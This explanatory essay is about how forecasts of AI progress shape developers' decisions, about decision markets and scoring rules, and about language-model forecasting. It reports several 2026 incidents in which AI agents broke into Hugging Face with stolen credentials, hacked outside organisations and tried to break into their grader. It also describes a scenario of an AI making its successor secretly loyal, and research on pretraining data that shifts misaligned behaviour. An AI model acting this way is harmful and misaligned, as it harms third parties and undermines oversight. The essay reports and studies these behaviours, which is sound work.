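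Even if it did, it may have picked a date it would have met anyway. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, the horizon had to double 2.75 times. At METR's doubling time since 2023, that would take until August 2026. The slower trend since 2019 gives January 2027, and the faster one since 2024 gives April 2026. Someone extrapolating these trends without knowing about the goal could therefore have predicted nearly the same date.

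This comparison is rough, because METR's horizon requires only a 50% success rate and most of its tasks are software tasks. METR also published these doubling times after OpenAI announced its dates. The trend reflects OpenAI's own efforts, so it can't show how fast progress would have been if the company had aimed at something else.

### Forecasts before the summer of 2026

In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, published an even bolder forecast, telling the American government that it expected AI to match the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a co-founder confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

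In February 2026, as the forecast date approached, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training models above a certain level of ability unless it could be certain they would be safe. This suggests that such a forecast is not enough to make a company slow down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." A forecast of imminent powerful AI can strengthen this argument, because a company that stops just before a breakthrough may lose its chance to influence what happens next.

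In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* extended the time-horizon trend to predict that in 2026 AI could do tasks that take people days, and in 2027 tasks that take them weeks. Quartz reported that the company also promised to organise talks with policymakers and other AI companies on how the industry might slow down together. The forecast may have helped prompt this promise, but the company was still raising money to expand, and had just raised $65 billion and filed for a stock market listing.

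### What prompted the pauses?

In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training.

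The table separates decisions made in response to something a model had already done from decisions based on a forecast of future models. The dates are in 2026.

| Decision | Reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| July–August: OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Incident |
| 7 August: OpenAI restricts where its staff can run Astra | Early evidence of critical hacking ability | Evidence about an existing model |
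| Around 1 September: Anthropic discloses a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Incident |
| 12 September: Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | Forecast and incident |
| 28 September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Evidence about an existing model |
| 30 November: Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | A higher safety standard for the next generation | Mostly an implied forecast |

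Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links Anthropic's summer pause directly to the incidents the company had disclosed in late July. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra didn't depend on a long-range forecast either. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. A developer can decide against releasing a model that already exceeds its instructions without predicting the abilities of future models, although every release decision involves a small forecast that the model will behave in use much as it did in tests.

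OpenAI's figures also show that holding back one model may barely slow research as a whole. In the week after the 7 August restrictions, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks staff moved some training and experiments to less restricted models.

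### Amodei's warning and the employees' letter

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the clearest example of a forecast used as a warning. He argued on 12 September that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them.

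The attack did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack was evidence of how such agents might behave, and the forecast was his reason for thinking that the next attack could be much worse. He credits both with changing his mind, so we can't tell from the essay what the forecast would have achieved alone, though Anthropic's earlier record suggests that it wouldn't have been enough.

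In an essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on the day the essay appeared. He also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in the preceding weeks, so the essay may have prompted the promise without being the source of the idea.

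Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump and Amodei both expected AI to become extremely powerful, but Trump took this as a reason to go faster. They disagreed about what to do, so a more accurate forecast might not have settled the disagreement.

Employees of AI companies and others also signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It's hard to trace any company's decision to the letter, because it circulated at the same time as the incidents and private discussions. Dean Ball, who signed it, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

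Such a slowdown could be detected only by comparing progress with a forecast. Suppose AI is forecast to improve four times as fast next year as it does now, and companies agree to limit themselves to twice today's rate. They would halve the expected progress, but someone comparing the two years would see only that progress had sped up. If the forecast was wrong, the agreement might have changed nothing.

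Amodei's botnet forecast will also be hard to judge by waiting until September 2027. If no such attack happens, his warning may have helped prevent it, or the danger may have been smaller than he thought. But he forecast what agents could do, and evaluators can test that on a simulated network.

### What has Anthropic done since October?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making an AI system behave as people intend) for the next generation than it had at the time. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay.

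This is the best evidence that expectations about future models changed a company's schedule. Because the model did not exist yet, the case for a higher standard had to rest on what Anthropic expected it to be able to do rather than on past misbehavior. However, the forecast is only implied, and the summer's incidents had already helped change Amodei's mind about the pace of development. Without them, Anthropic might have kept the original schedule.

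Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei described the resulting delays as costly. Such changes are better evidence of a real effect than an essay is, because they take time and money the company could have spent on its next product.

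*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a trial rule aimed more directly at a forecast danger. The rule requires Anthropic to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. It is meant as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

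Amodei calls it a small step, and a calculation shows why. Suppose research is twice as fast with the previous model as without AI, and 2.2 times as fast with the new one. If researchers keep using the previous model for the 14 days, they lose 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of unaided research, which they could make up in about 1.3 days with the new model. The rule would matter much more if a single new model doubled the speed of research.

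According to Alberto, some readers saw the September essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion, so it had already sold those shares when it announced the delay. A reputation for safety can still attract customers and staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He hopes this will push competitors to copy the practice.

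Outsiders know the old and new training dates only from Anthropic's announcement. The outside evaluators, who have now started work, could compare the announcement with internal plans and check whether the company was ready to begin training in November. Memos written before the decision could also show whether managers based their arguments on a forecast, an incident or a practical problem such as unfinished security systems.

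### Forecasts as training data

Forecasts may also affect AI without changing anyone's plans, because developers train language models on text that includes predictions about AI. If much of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, a model may learn that AI assistants behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text.

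The team trained one model on ordinary text, including its usual discussion of AI. For a second model, it used a list of terms to filter out most of that discussion, which removed about 9% of the documents in the main training stage, and repeated other text to replace them. The team trained two more models on the ordinary text plus documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly. The documents took forms such as research papers, news stories and science fiction.

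The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. One question was based on a passage in *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, in which an AI system plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The options were to build a successor that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly follows the model's own. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in these questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

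| Training text | Misaligned answers, matching documents | Misaligned answers, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The two models with added documents received the same amount of extra text about similar situations, so the difference between 51% and 9% comes mainly from how the AI systems in that text behaved. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the aligned model hadn't just memorised answers to the situations in its documents. Removing discussion of AI helped less than adding good examples, perhaps because a model trained without text about such situations has little to guide it.

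The evidence that gloomy text makes models worse is weaker. Each question had two answers, and the team reversed their order in half of the prompts, so random guessing would give 50%. A score of 51% therefore doesn't show a general preference for misbehaviour. Misaligned examples also didn't change the average score on the textbook questions. Removing ordinary discussion of AI lowered the scores on both sets of questions, which is better evidence.

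Companies train language models further before releasing them, which could erase these effects. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training on example conversations and on preferences between answers, then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the questions with matching documents, the model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers 34% of the time and the one trained on aligned examples 9%, so the gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. The model trained on misaligned examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later, but some other ways of adding misaligned examples left a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

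Developers can use the method without restarting training. Adding aligned examples only in the last 1% of initial training produced a finished model that gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. Models given aligned examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

The team couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random starting points, so chance may explain some of the differences. They also used no reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones. Choosing between two written actions is much simpler than carrying out a long task with real tools, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

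The experiment also did not separate the effect of forecasts from that of other writing about AI. The added documents described what AI systems did and often explained why the systems rejected the alternative, which is closer to teaching by example than to forecasting. To isolate the effect of forecasts, researchers could train one model on predictions that future AI will deceive its developers and another on predictions that it will be honest, with no examples of either behaviour in the added text.

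## How can one forecast before the designers have decided?

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model would have spoiled any forecast that relied on the old schedule. Forecasters can avoid predicting such decisions by making a conditional forecast for each option, such as one release date if training starts in November and another if it starts in January. But "if" can mean two things, and the right forecast depends on which one the forecaster means.

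### Decisions observed and decisions imposed

Suppose a firm tests each new product privately and releases only those that pass, which is half of them. A product that passes has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident after release, while one that fails would have a 20% chance. An outsider who never sees the tests but learns that the firm has released a product should forecast 2%, because the firm releases only products that pass.

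Now suppose a contract forces the firm to release the product on a fixed date, whatever the tests show. The release then reveals nothing about the tests, and the forecast is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

Statisticians write the first forecast as P(incident | release) and the second as P(incident | do(release)), where "do" means someone imposes the decision from outside. The two differ because the product's quality affects both the decision and the outcome, which is called confounding.

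An insurer that covers products the firm chooses to release needs the 2% figure, but a board considering whether to promise customers a launch date needs the 11% figure. If the board relies on the firm's record instead, it will underestimate the risk more than fivefold. More data on released products won't correct the mistake, because all of those products passed the tests. Someone who can see the test results avoids this problem, since the risk is 2% after a pass and 20% after a fail under either meaning of "if".

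Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, likewise require that a forecast used to choose an action give that action's causal effect. They also show that conditional forecasts can be true when no unconditional forecast can. For example, a delivery might have a 60% chance of being late if managers do nothing and a 20% chance if they act. If they act only when the published chance is at least 50%, publishing 60% lowers the chance to 20%, and publishing 20% leaves it at 60%. A forecast that gives both chances with their conditions is correct whatever the managers decide.

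The pair of conditional forecasts works only if the forecast affects deliveries solely through the managers' decision. If the published figures also make the drivers hurry, the chance of delay may be below 60% even when the managers do nothing. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows just which variables affect which can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. The forecaster can add the drivers' reaction to the condition, but each yes-or-no reaction doubles the number of forecasts, so three reactions require eight.

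### Why decision markets can reward misleading forecasts

In a prediction market, experts earn money by making the market's forecast more accurate. The economist Robin Hanson proposed extending this idea to decision markets, which have a separate forecast for each possible action. The decision maker chooses the action with the best forecast and cancels all bets on the others, because nobody will see how those would have turned out.

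*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who uses a decision market to choose between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. One expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she corrects only the forecast for A, the manager still hires B, and she earns nothing because the market cancels the bets on A. If she also lowers the forecast for B to 69%, the manager hires A. The market then pays her for improving the forecast for A and cancels the bets on B, so she loses nothing by lying about B. The manager ends up with a developer who, by the expert's own estimate, is 10 percentage points less likely to finish on time.

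Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They showed that a single expert can have a similar reason to lie, even when the decision maker uses a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is proper if experts who can't influence the outcome get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One example is the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower result is better.

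In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. If the expert reports this honestly, the decision maker chooses the first option and the expert's expected squared error is 0.25. If she reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the decision maker chooses the second and her expected error falls to 0.19, because the worse option is easier to predict. Her record will also look well calibrated, since the chosen option does succeed 25% of the time.

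Engineers who are judged on their forecasts could have the same incentive to favour a familiar, mediocre design over a promising one with uncertain results. Checking their forecasts against the products the company built wouldn't reveal this.

### Random decisions and their cost

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by giving every action some chance of being chosen. The decision maker announces a rule that turns the final forecasts into probabilities, draws an action at random and divides each expert's score by the probability of the action drawn. If action a has probability d(a) and its forecast would ordinarily earn a score of s(a), its contribution to the expected score is

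d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = s(a)

The probability cancels out, so an expert can no longer gain by changing which action is likely.

Suppose the manager hires the market's favourite with a probability of 90% and the other developer with a probability of 10%. Raising the forecast for A from 60% to the correct 70% reduces the expected squared error by 0.1², or 0.01, and the expert now gains 0.01 on average, whichever developer is the favourite. She loses 0.11², or about 0.012, by lowering the forecast for B from the correct 80% to 69%, so she no longer benefits from lying.

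To keep the experts honest, the manager has to hire the weaker developer one time in ten, which lowers the average chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79%. If she did so only one time in a hundred, the loss would be a tenth of a percentage point, but she would have to multiply some payments by 100 instead of 10. Chen and colleagues prove that every market of this kind that strictly rewards honesty must give each action some chance of being chosen, and that the decision maker's largest possible loss grows without limit as any of those chances approaches zero. They also doubt that managers would keep a promise to sometimes hire the weaker developer. Once the forecasts are in, the manager does better by hiring the stronger one, and experts who expect this have the same reason to lie as before.

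Random decisions are even less attractive when a bad choice can hurt people. The firm in the earlier example could measure the risk of its failed products by releasing one in 20 of them at random, but incidents would rise from 1% to 1.5% of all products developed. The firm would also learn slowly, because it would have to develop about 200 products to expect a single incident among the failed ones it released.

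*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring experts on their forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. For example, both developers could complete the same trial task, and experts could forecast their results. Every forecast would get a score, and the manager could always hire the better candidate. However, this helps only to the extent that success in the trial predicts success in the project.

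A decision maker can also pay the expert according to how well the decision turns out. This gives the expert a reason to recommend the best option, but not to report its probability of success accurately. If two options succeed 50% and 25% of the time, reporting 90% and 10% leads to the same choice and the same pay as reporting the true probabilities. Boeken and colleagues show that a small bonus for accuracy can fix this. If the expert earns one point for a success and up to 0.2 points for accuracy, promoting the worse option loses her 0.25 points on average and gains her at most 0.2. The decision maker has to know in advance that the options' probabilities of success differ by more than the maximum bonus.

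These schemes assume the experts have no other interest in the decision. Designers often do, since a team may lose its budget if the company chooses a rival design. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules meant to keep forecasts truthful even then. Any such rule has to offset the designer's stake, which may be much larger than a forecasting prize.

### Can a scoring rule keep a single forecast honest?

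Many published forecasts give a single unconditional probability. A forecaster may know how people will react and be able to find a fixed point, a forecast that comes true once they have reacted. But she may get a better score by publishing something else. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives the best expected score only to honest reports when forecasts have no influence.

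For example, the managers reduce delays in proportion to the published risk, so a forecast of p makes the chance of a late delivery 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 40% is accurate because it produces a 40% chance, and its expected squared error is 0.2400. If the forecaster publishes 42.5% instead, the managers work slightly harder and the chance falls to 38.75%. Her forecast is off by almost four points, but its expected squared error is only 0.2388 because, as in the coin example, a more one-sided outcome is easier to predict.

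With squared-error scoring and a linear reaction, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the outcome equals the slope of the reaction times the forecast's distance from 50%, unless the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%. Here the gap is 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.75 points. Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors above 5–10% were common in simulations with simple reactions of this kind. They haven't measured how often real forecasters shift their forecasts this way to score better, and a forecaster would need to know a lot about how her audience will respond to do it.

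When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. For example, if the penalty for a small error grows with the probability p as e^(Kp), the gap between the forecast and the truth is at most the steepness of the reaction divided by K. Limiting the gap to one percentage point when the steepness is 0.5 requires K = 50, which makes the penalty for an error at 60% about 150 times the penalty for the same error at 50%. An AI model trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well only at probabilities where errors are penalized heavily. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero for every reaction of a given strength.

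Another solution is to stop rewarding forecasters for making events more predictable. If q is the real chance once people have reacted, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures the forecast's inaccuracy and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Publishing 42.5% instead of 40% increases the first term from 0 to 0.0014 but reduces the second from 0.2400 to 0.2373. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasters on an estimate of the first term alone, which makes 40% the best report again. The estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast and condition, which a factory with hundreds of shipments has but a company that trains one flagship model a year does not.

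Oesterheld and colleagues also consider using many forecasters. If each trader in a prediction market has little influence on the market's forecast, nobody gains much by steering the outcome, and the forecast ends up close to a true one.

### Using the forecast as an input

To predict how people will react to a new forecast, one can add past forecasts to the data. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, treat the published prediction as one of the causes of the outcome and fit a second model to both. They want to estimate

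M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for a case with features x if someone publishes the prediction ŷ.

This can be impossible even with unlimited data. Suppose x is a machine's age in years, and a maintenance company always forecasts x faults for the coming year. The forecasts are right every time, so a four-year-old machine has four faults. Two explanations fit equally well:

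faults = x

faults = 1.5x − 0.5ŷ

Under the first explanation, the forecasts have no effect. Under the second, technicians read them and prevent one fault for every two predicted. If the company stopped publishing forecasts, the machine would have four faults under the first and six under the second. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because ŷ was always equal to x.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which one can isolate the effect of predictions. The simplest is when the predictions contain some randomness. If the company adds random errors to its forecasts, machines of the same age get different forecasts, and comparing the machines' faults shows the effect of the forecasts. The comparison covers only the range of forecasts that the random errors produced. The company also has to deliberately give some customers worse information. A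 bank would have to charge borrowers random interest rates, which regulators don't allow.

The effect of forecasts can also be detected when the prediction formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the company forecasts x + 0.1x² faults for a machine of age x, and age itself raises the number of faults in a straight line. If the forecasts have no effect, a plot of faults against age will also be straight. If technicians prevent one fault for every two predicted, faults will follow x − 0.05x², and the bend in the plot will be evidence of their work. But the same bend would appear if old machines aged more slowly, so the method depends on knowing the true shape of the ageing effect.

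In the last situation, predictions fall into classes. If the company sends a warning for every machine that runs above 80 °C, machines at 79.9 °C and 80.1 °C are almost identical except for the warning. If 10% of the cooler ones and 6% of the hotter ones break down, the warnings probably caused the difference. This estimate holds near 80 °C but may be quite wrong at 100 °C, unless warnings have the same effect at every temperature.

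Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on American census data with simulated reactions. It worked when one of the three conditions held. When none did, forecasts under a new model were worse with the predictions as an input than without them. The theory also assumes that a prediction affects only the case it concerns. This assumption suits machine faults better than an industry roadmap that every company reads. Even with good data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend small changes to a prediction model over large ones, because estimates far from past predictions rely more on assumptions.

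### AI forecasts that assume full speed

Forecasts of AI progress are often conditional too. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasters don't have to predict laws, safety pauses or falling investor confidence. But OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, so checking whether such a forecast's dates were right is no longer enough to judge it.

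A forecast that assumes full speed also depends on whether companies are seen working at that speed or are forced to. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to be two or six years away at full speed, and companies slow down only if it is two years away, because fast progress produces alarming incidents. Anyone who sees companies still working at full speed should then expect the milestone in six years. If a government forced companies to work at full speed regardless, the average forecast would be four years. This kind of confounding is realistic, since the pauses of 2026 mostly followed incidents or evidence about existing models.

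If a forecast's assumption fails, the simplest response is to cancel the forecast, as decision markets cancel bets on actions nobody took. Boeken and colleagues distinguish between correctness under conditions that can occur and correctness under conditions that can't, and only the first can be checked directly against outcomes. Cancelling is fair if the forecaster said in advance what would count as failure. The assumption that companies work as fast as is technically feasible is never strictly true, because every project loses some time to shortages, illness or reviews, so a forecaster who hasn't set a limit can excuse any miss. A usable condition might be that no leading company stops training its best models for more than a month.

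Forecasters who make a conditional forecast can have more of their predictions scored if they also give the probability of the condition and a second forecast in case the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that companies continue at full speed, and a chance of reaching a milestone by 2029 of 60% if they do and 30% if they don't. The overall chance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. If companies slow down and miss the milestone, the squared error is 0.64 for the 80% forecast and 0.09 for the 30% forecast. The 60% forecast stays unscored, but readers can see that the forecaster expected companies to continue at full speed and was wrong.

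When a forecast's assumption fails, the outcome can still provide some evidence about the forecast. Suppose a forecast says that companies working at full speed will reach a milestone in 18 to 48 months, but they stop work for four months in total. If they reach it after 15 months, the forecast was too slow, because they would have got there even sooner without the pause. If they take 60 months, the forecast was too fast, because the pause explains only about four months of the delay, provided they resumed where they had left off. On the same condition, a result of 50 months is consistent with the forecast, because it includes about 46 months of work.

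Subtracting the lost time doesn't work if companies slow down without stopping. In that case the judge can put the actual inputs into the forecaster's model. For example, a forecaster might assume that computing power will quadruple in a year and use a model in which time horizons double whenever computing power does. If computing power only doubles and the horizon also doubles, her forecast for the year was double the actual horizon, but the relation held. If computing power doubles and the horizon grows by only 20%, the relation failed too. The forecaster has to publish the model beforehand, or she could adjust the relation to fit the results.

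This check matters for the AI Futures Project because its dates also depend on assumptions other than speed. Changing one uncertain setting in its model can shift the dates by about two decades, and a pause of a few months can't explain a miss of that size.

### Practical methods

For the laptop in the earlier examples, forecasters can separate what they know about the machine from their guesses about its designers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the designers keep the 50 watt-hour battery and the dim screen. If they choose the 75 watt-hour battery instead, they are equally likely to keep the screen dim or make it brighter.

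| Designers' choice | Probability | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Small battery, dim screen | 40% | 5 hours |
| Large battery, dim screen | 30% | 7.5 hours |
| Large battery, bright screen | 30% | 6 hours |

The average of 6.05 hours doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, since the laptop may run for as little as 5 hours or as much as 7.5. Separate forecasts are also easier to revise and to learn from. If the company announces the large battery, the forecaster can raise the average to 6.75 hours without redoing the physics. If the laptop then runs for only 5.5 hours, she will know she has missed something about the machine or the list of choices, because no combination in the table gives that result.

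The probabilities are the weak part of the forecast, especially if designers will read it. A forecaster can leave them out and publish the three running times as scenarios. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures for different levels of pollution, an example Boeken and colleagues also use. Scenarios suit readers who will make the choice themselves, such as the laptop's designers. They are less useful to a shop that needs to know how likely each running time is to decide how many laptops to order. The scenarios can also omit the choice the designers eventually make, such as a new processor that halves power consumption.

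Forecasting only a short time ahead avoids the problem when a design is already fixed. If engineers have a 5% chance each month of redesigning a product, it has an 86% chance of lasting three months unchanged, 54% for a year and 29% for two years. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid-19 forecasters who similarly kept to short periods, in which new public-health measures would have little effect. But someone planning a factory that takes three years to build can't use a three-month forecast.

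For long forecasts, it helps to agree in advance on what will trigger a revision. The trigger can be news, such as a new battery supplier or a change in how a company trains its AI models. News triggers are faster than restarting from the latest reading after a break, because forecasters don't have to wait for the first bad forecast. They also need a trigger based on errors, since companies don't announce every change. If errors follow a normal distribution, one in 22 will be more than two standard deviations from zero by chance. Requiring two such errors in a row on the same side makes false alarms rare but slows detection. A break that shifts the average error by two standard deviations has only a one in four chance of setting off the trigger in its first two periods.

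The best starting point is usually to separate questions about the machine from questions about its designers' choices, because most engineering knowledge still applies when plans change. This works poorly when the designers might do something nobody has thought of. In that case, a short forecast horizon with good triggers for revising the forecast is safer.

### Do more capable language models forecast better?

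Forecasters increasingly use language models, which can answer many conditional questions cheaply. But Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models are worse at forecasting quantities that grow faster than linearly and might suddenly change course.

The clearest test used 50 simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until public-health measures made them peak and fall. The models received 60 steps of the growth phase as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead, giving five points of a probability distribution each time. Across 27 models, those with higher capability on Epoch's index tended to forecast worse (rank correlation −0.62). When the quantity grew linearly before a similar drop, more capable models tended to forecast better (+0.61). The possibility of a drop was therefore not enough to make more capable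 models forecast worse.

More capable models detected the exponential growth and extrapolated it further. They raised the 90th percentile of their forecasts, the value the outcome should stay below nine times out of ten, but hardly changed the 10th. When growth stopped, the 90th percentile was far too high.

This happened with real data too. Merrill and colleagues used 1,339 records of measles in American states from 1928 to 1962, without selecting seasons by severity. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64, but worse 20 weeks ahead, with a correlation of −0.41. The team also found this reversal for Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but they had chosen those cases because they knew the trend had broken. Influenza, which grew less explosively, didn't show the reversal.

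AI forecasters are commonly scored on yes-or-no questions, which can miss large errors in the rest of the forecast. Suppose two models both give an 80% chance that cases will exceed 150, but one puts its 90th percentile at 1,000 and the other at 100,000. If there are 200 cases, both have the same squared error on the yes-or-no question. The standard penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the amount by which it exceeds the outcome, which is 80 for the first model and 9,980 for the second. When Merrill and colleagues converted forecasts from a strategy game into yes-or-no answers, the more capable models scored better, although they had scored worse on the whole distribution.

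Comparing two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model helped separate possible causes. When growth departed from its earlier trend, the larger model made worse forecasts, and so did versions trained further to follow instructions. That further training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger.

Adding a sentence saying that the trend might not continue doesn't reliably improve a model's forecasts. It didn't help with Covid-19 or hyperinflation, and helped only partly with house prices. Naming the country and date made more capable models better at forecasting Covid-19, but naming the hyperinflations made no difference, even though models asked about them directly recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed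 the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues limited how much the models could reason in most of these tests, though the effect in the strategy game was stronger among models that did reason. They didn't test data on technology. Falling costs may cause less trouble, because a forecast that extends the fall too far can't go below zero. AI time horizons are a closer match, since they have grown exponentially and some researchers expect a plateau. Someone who asks a language model to forecast them could ask separately for the probability of a plateau, a forecast with one, and a forecast without one. The model would then have to estimate how likely a plateau is instead of mentioning it and following the trend.
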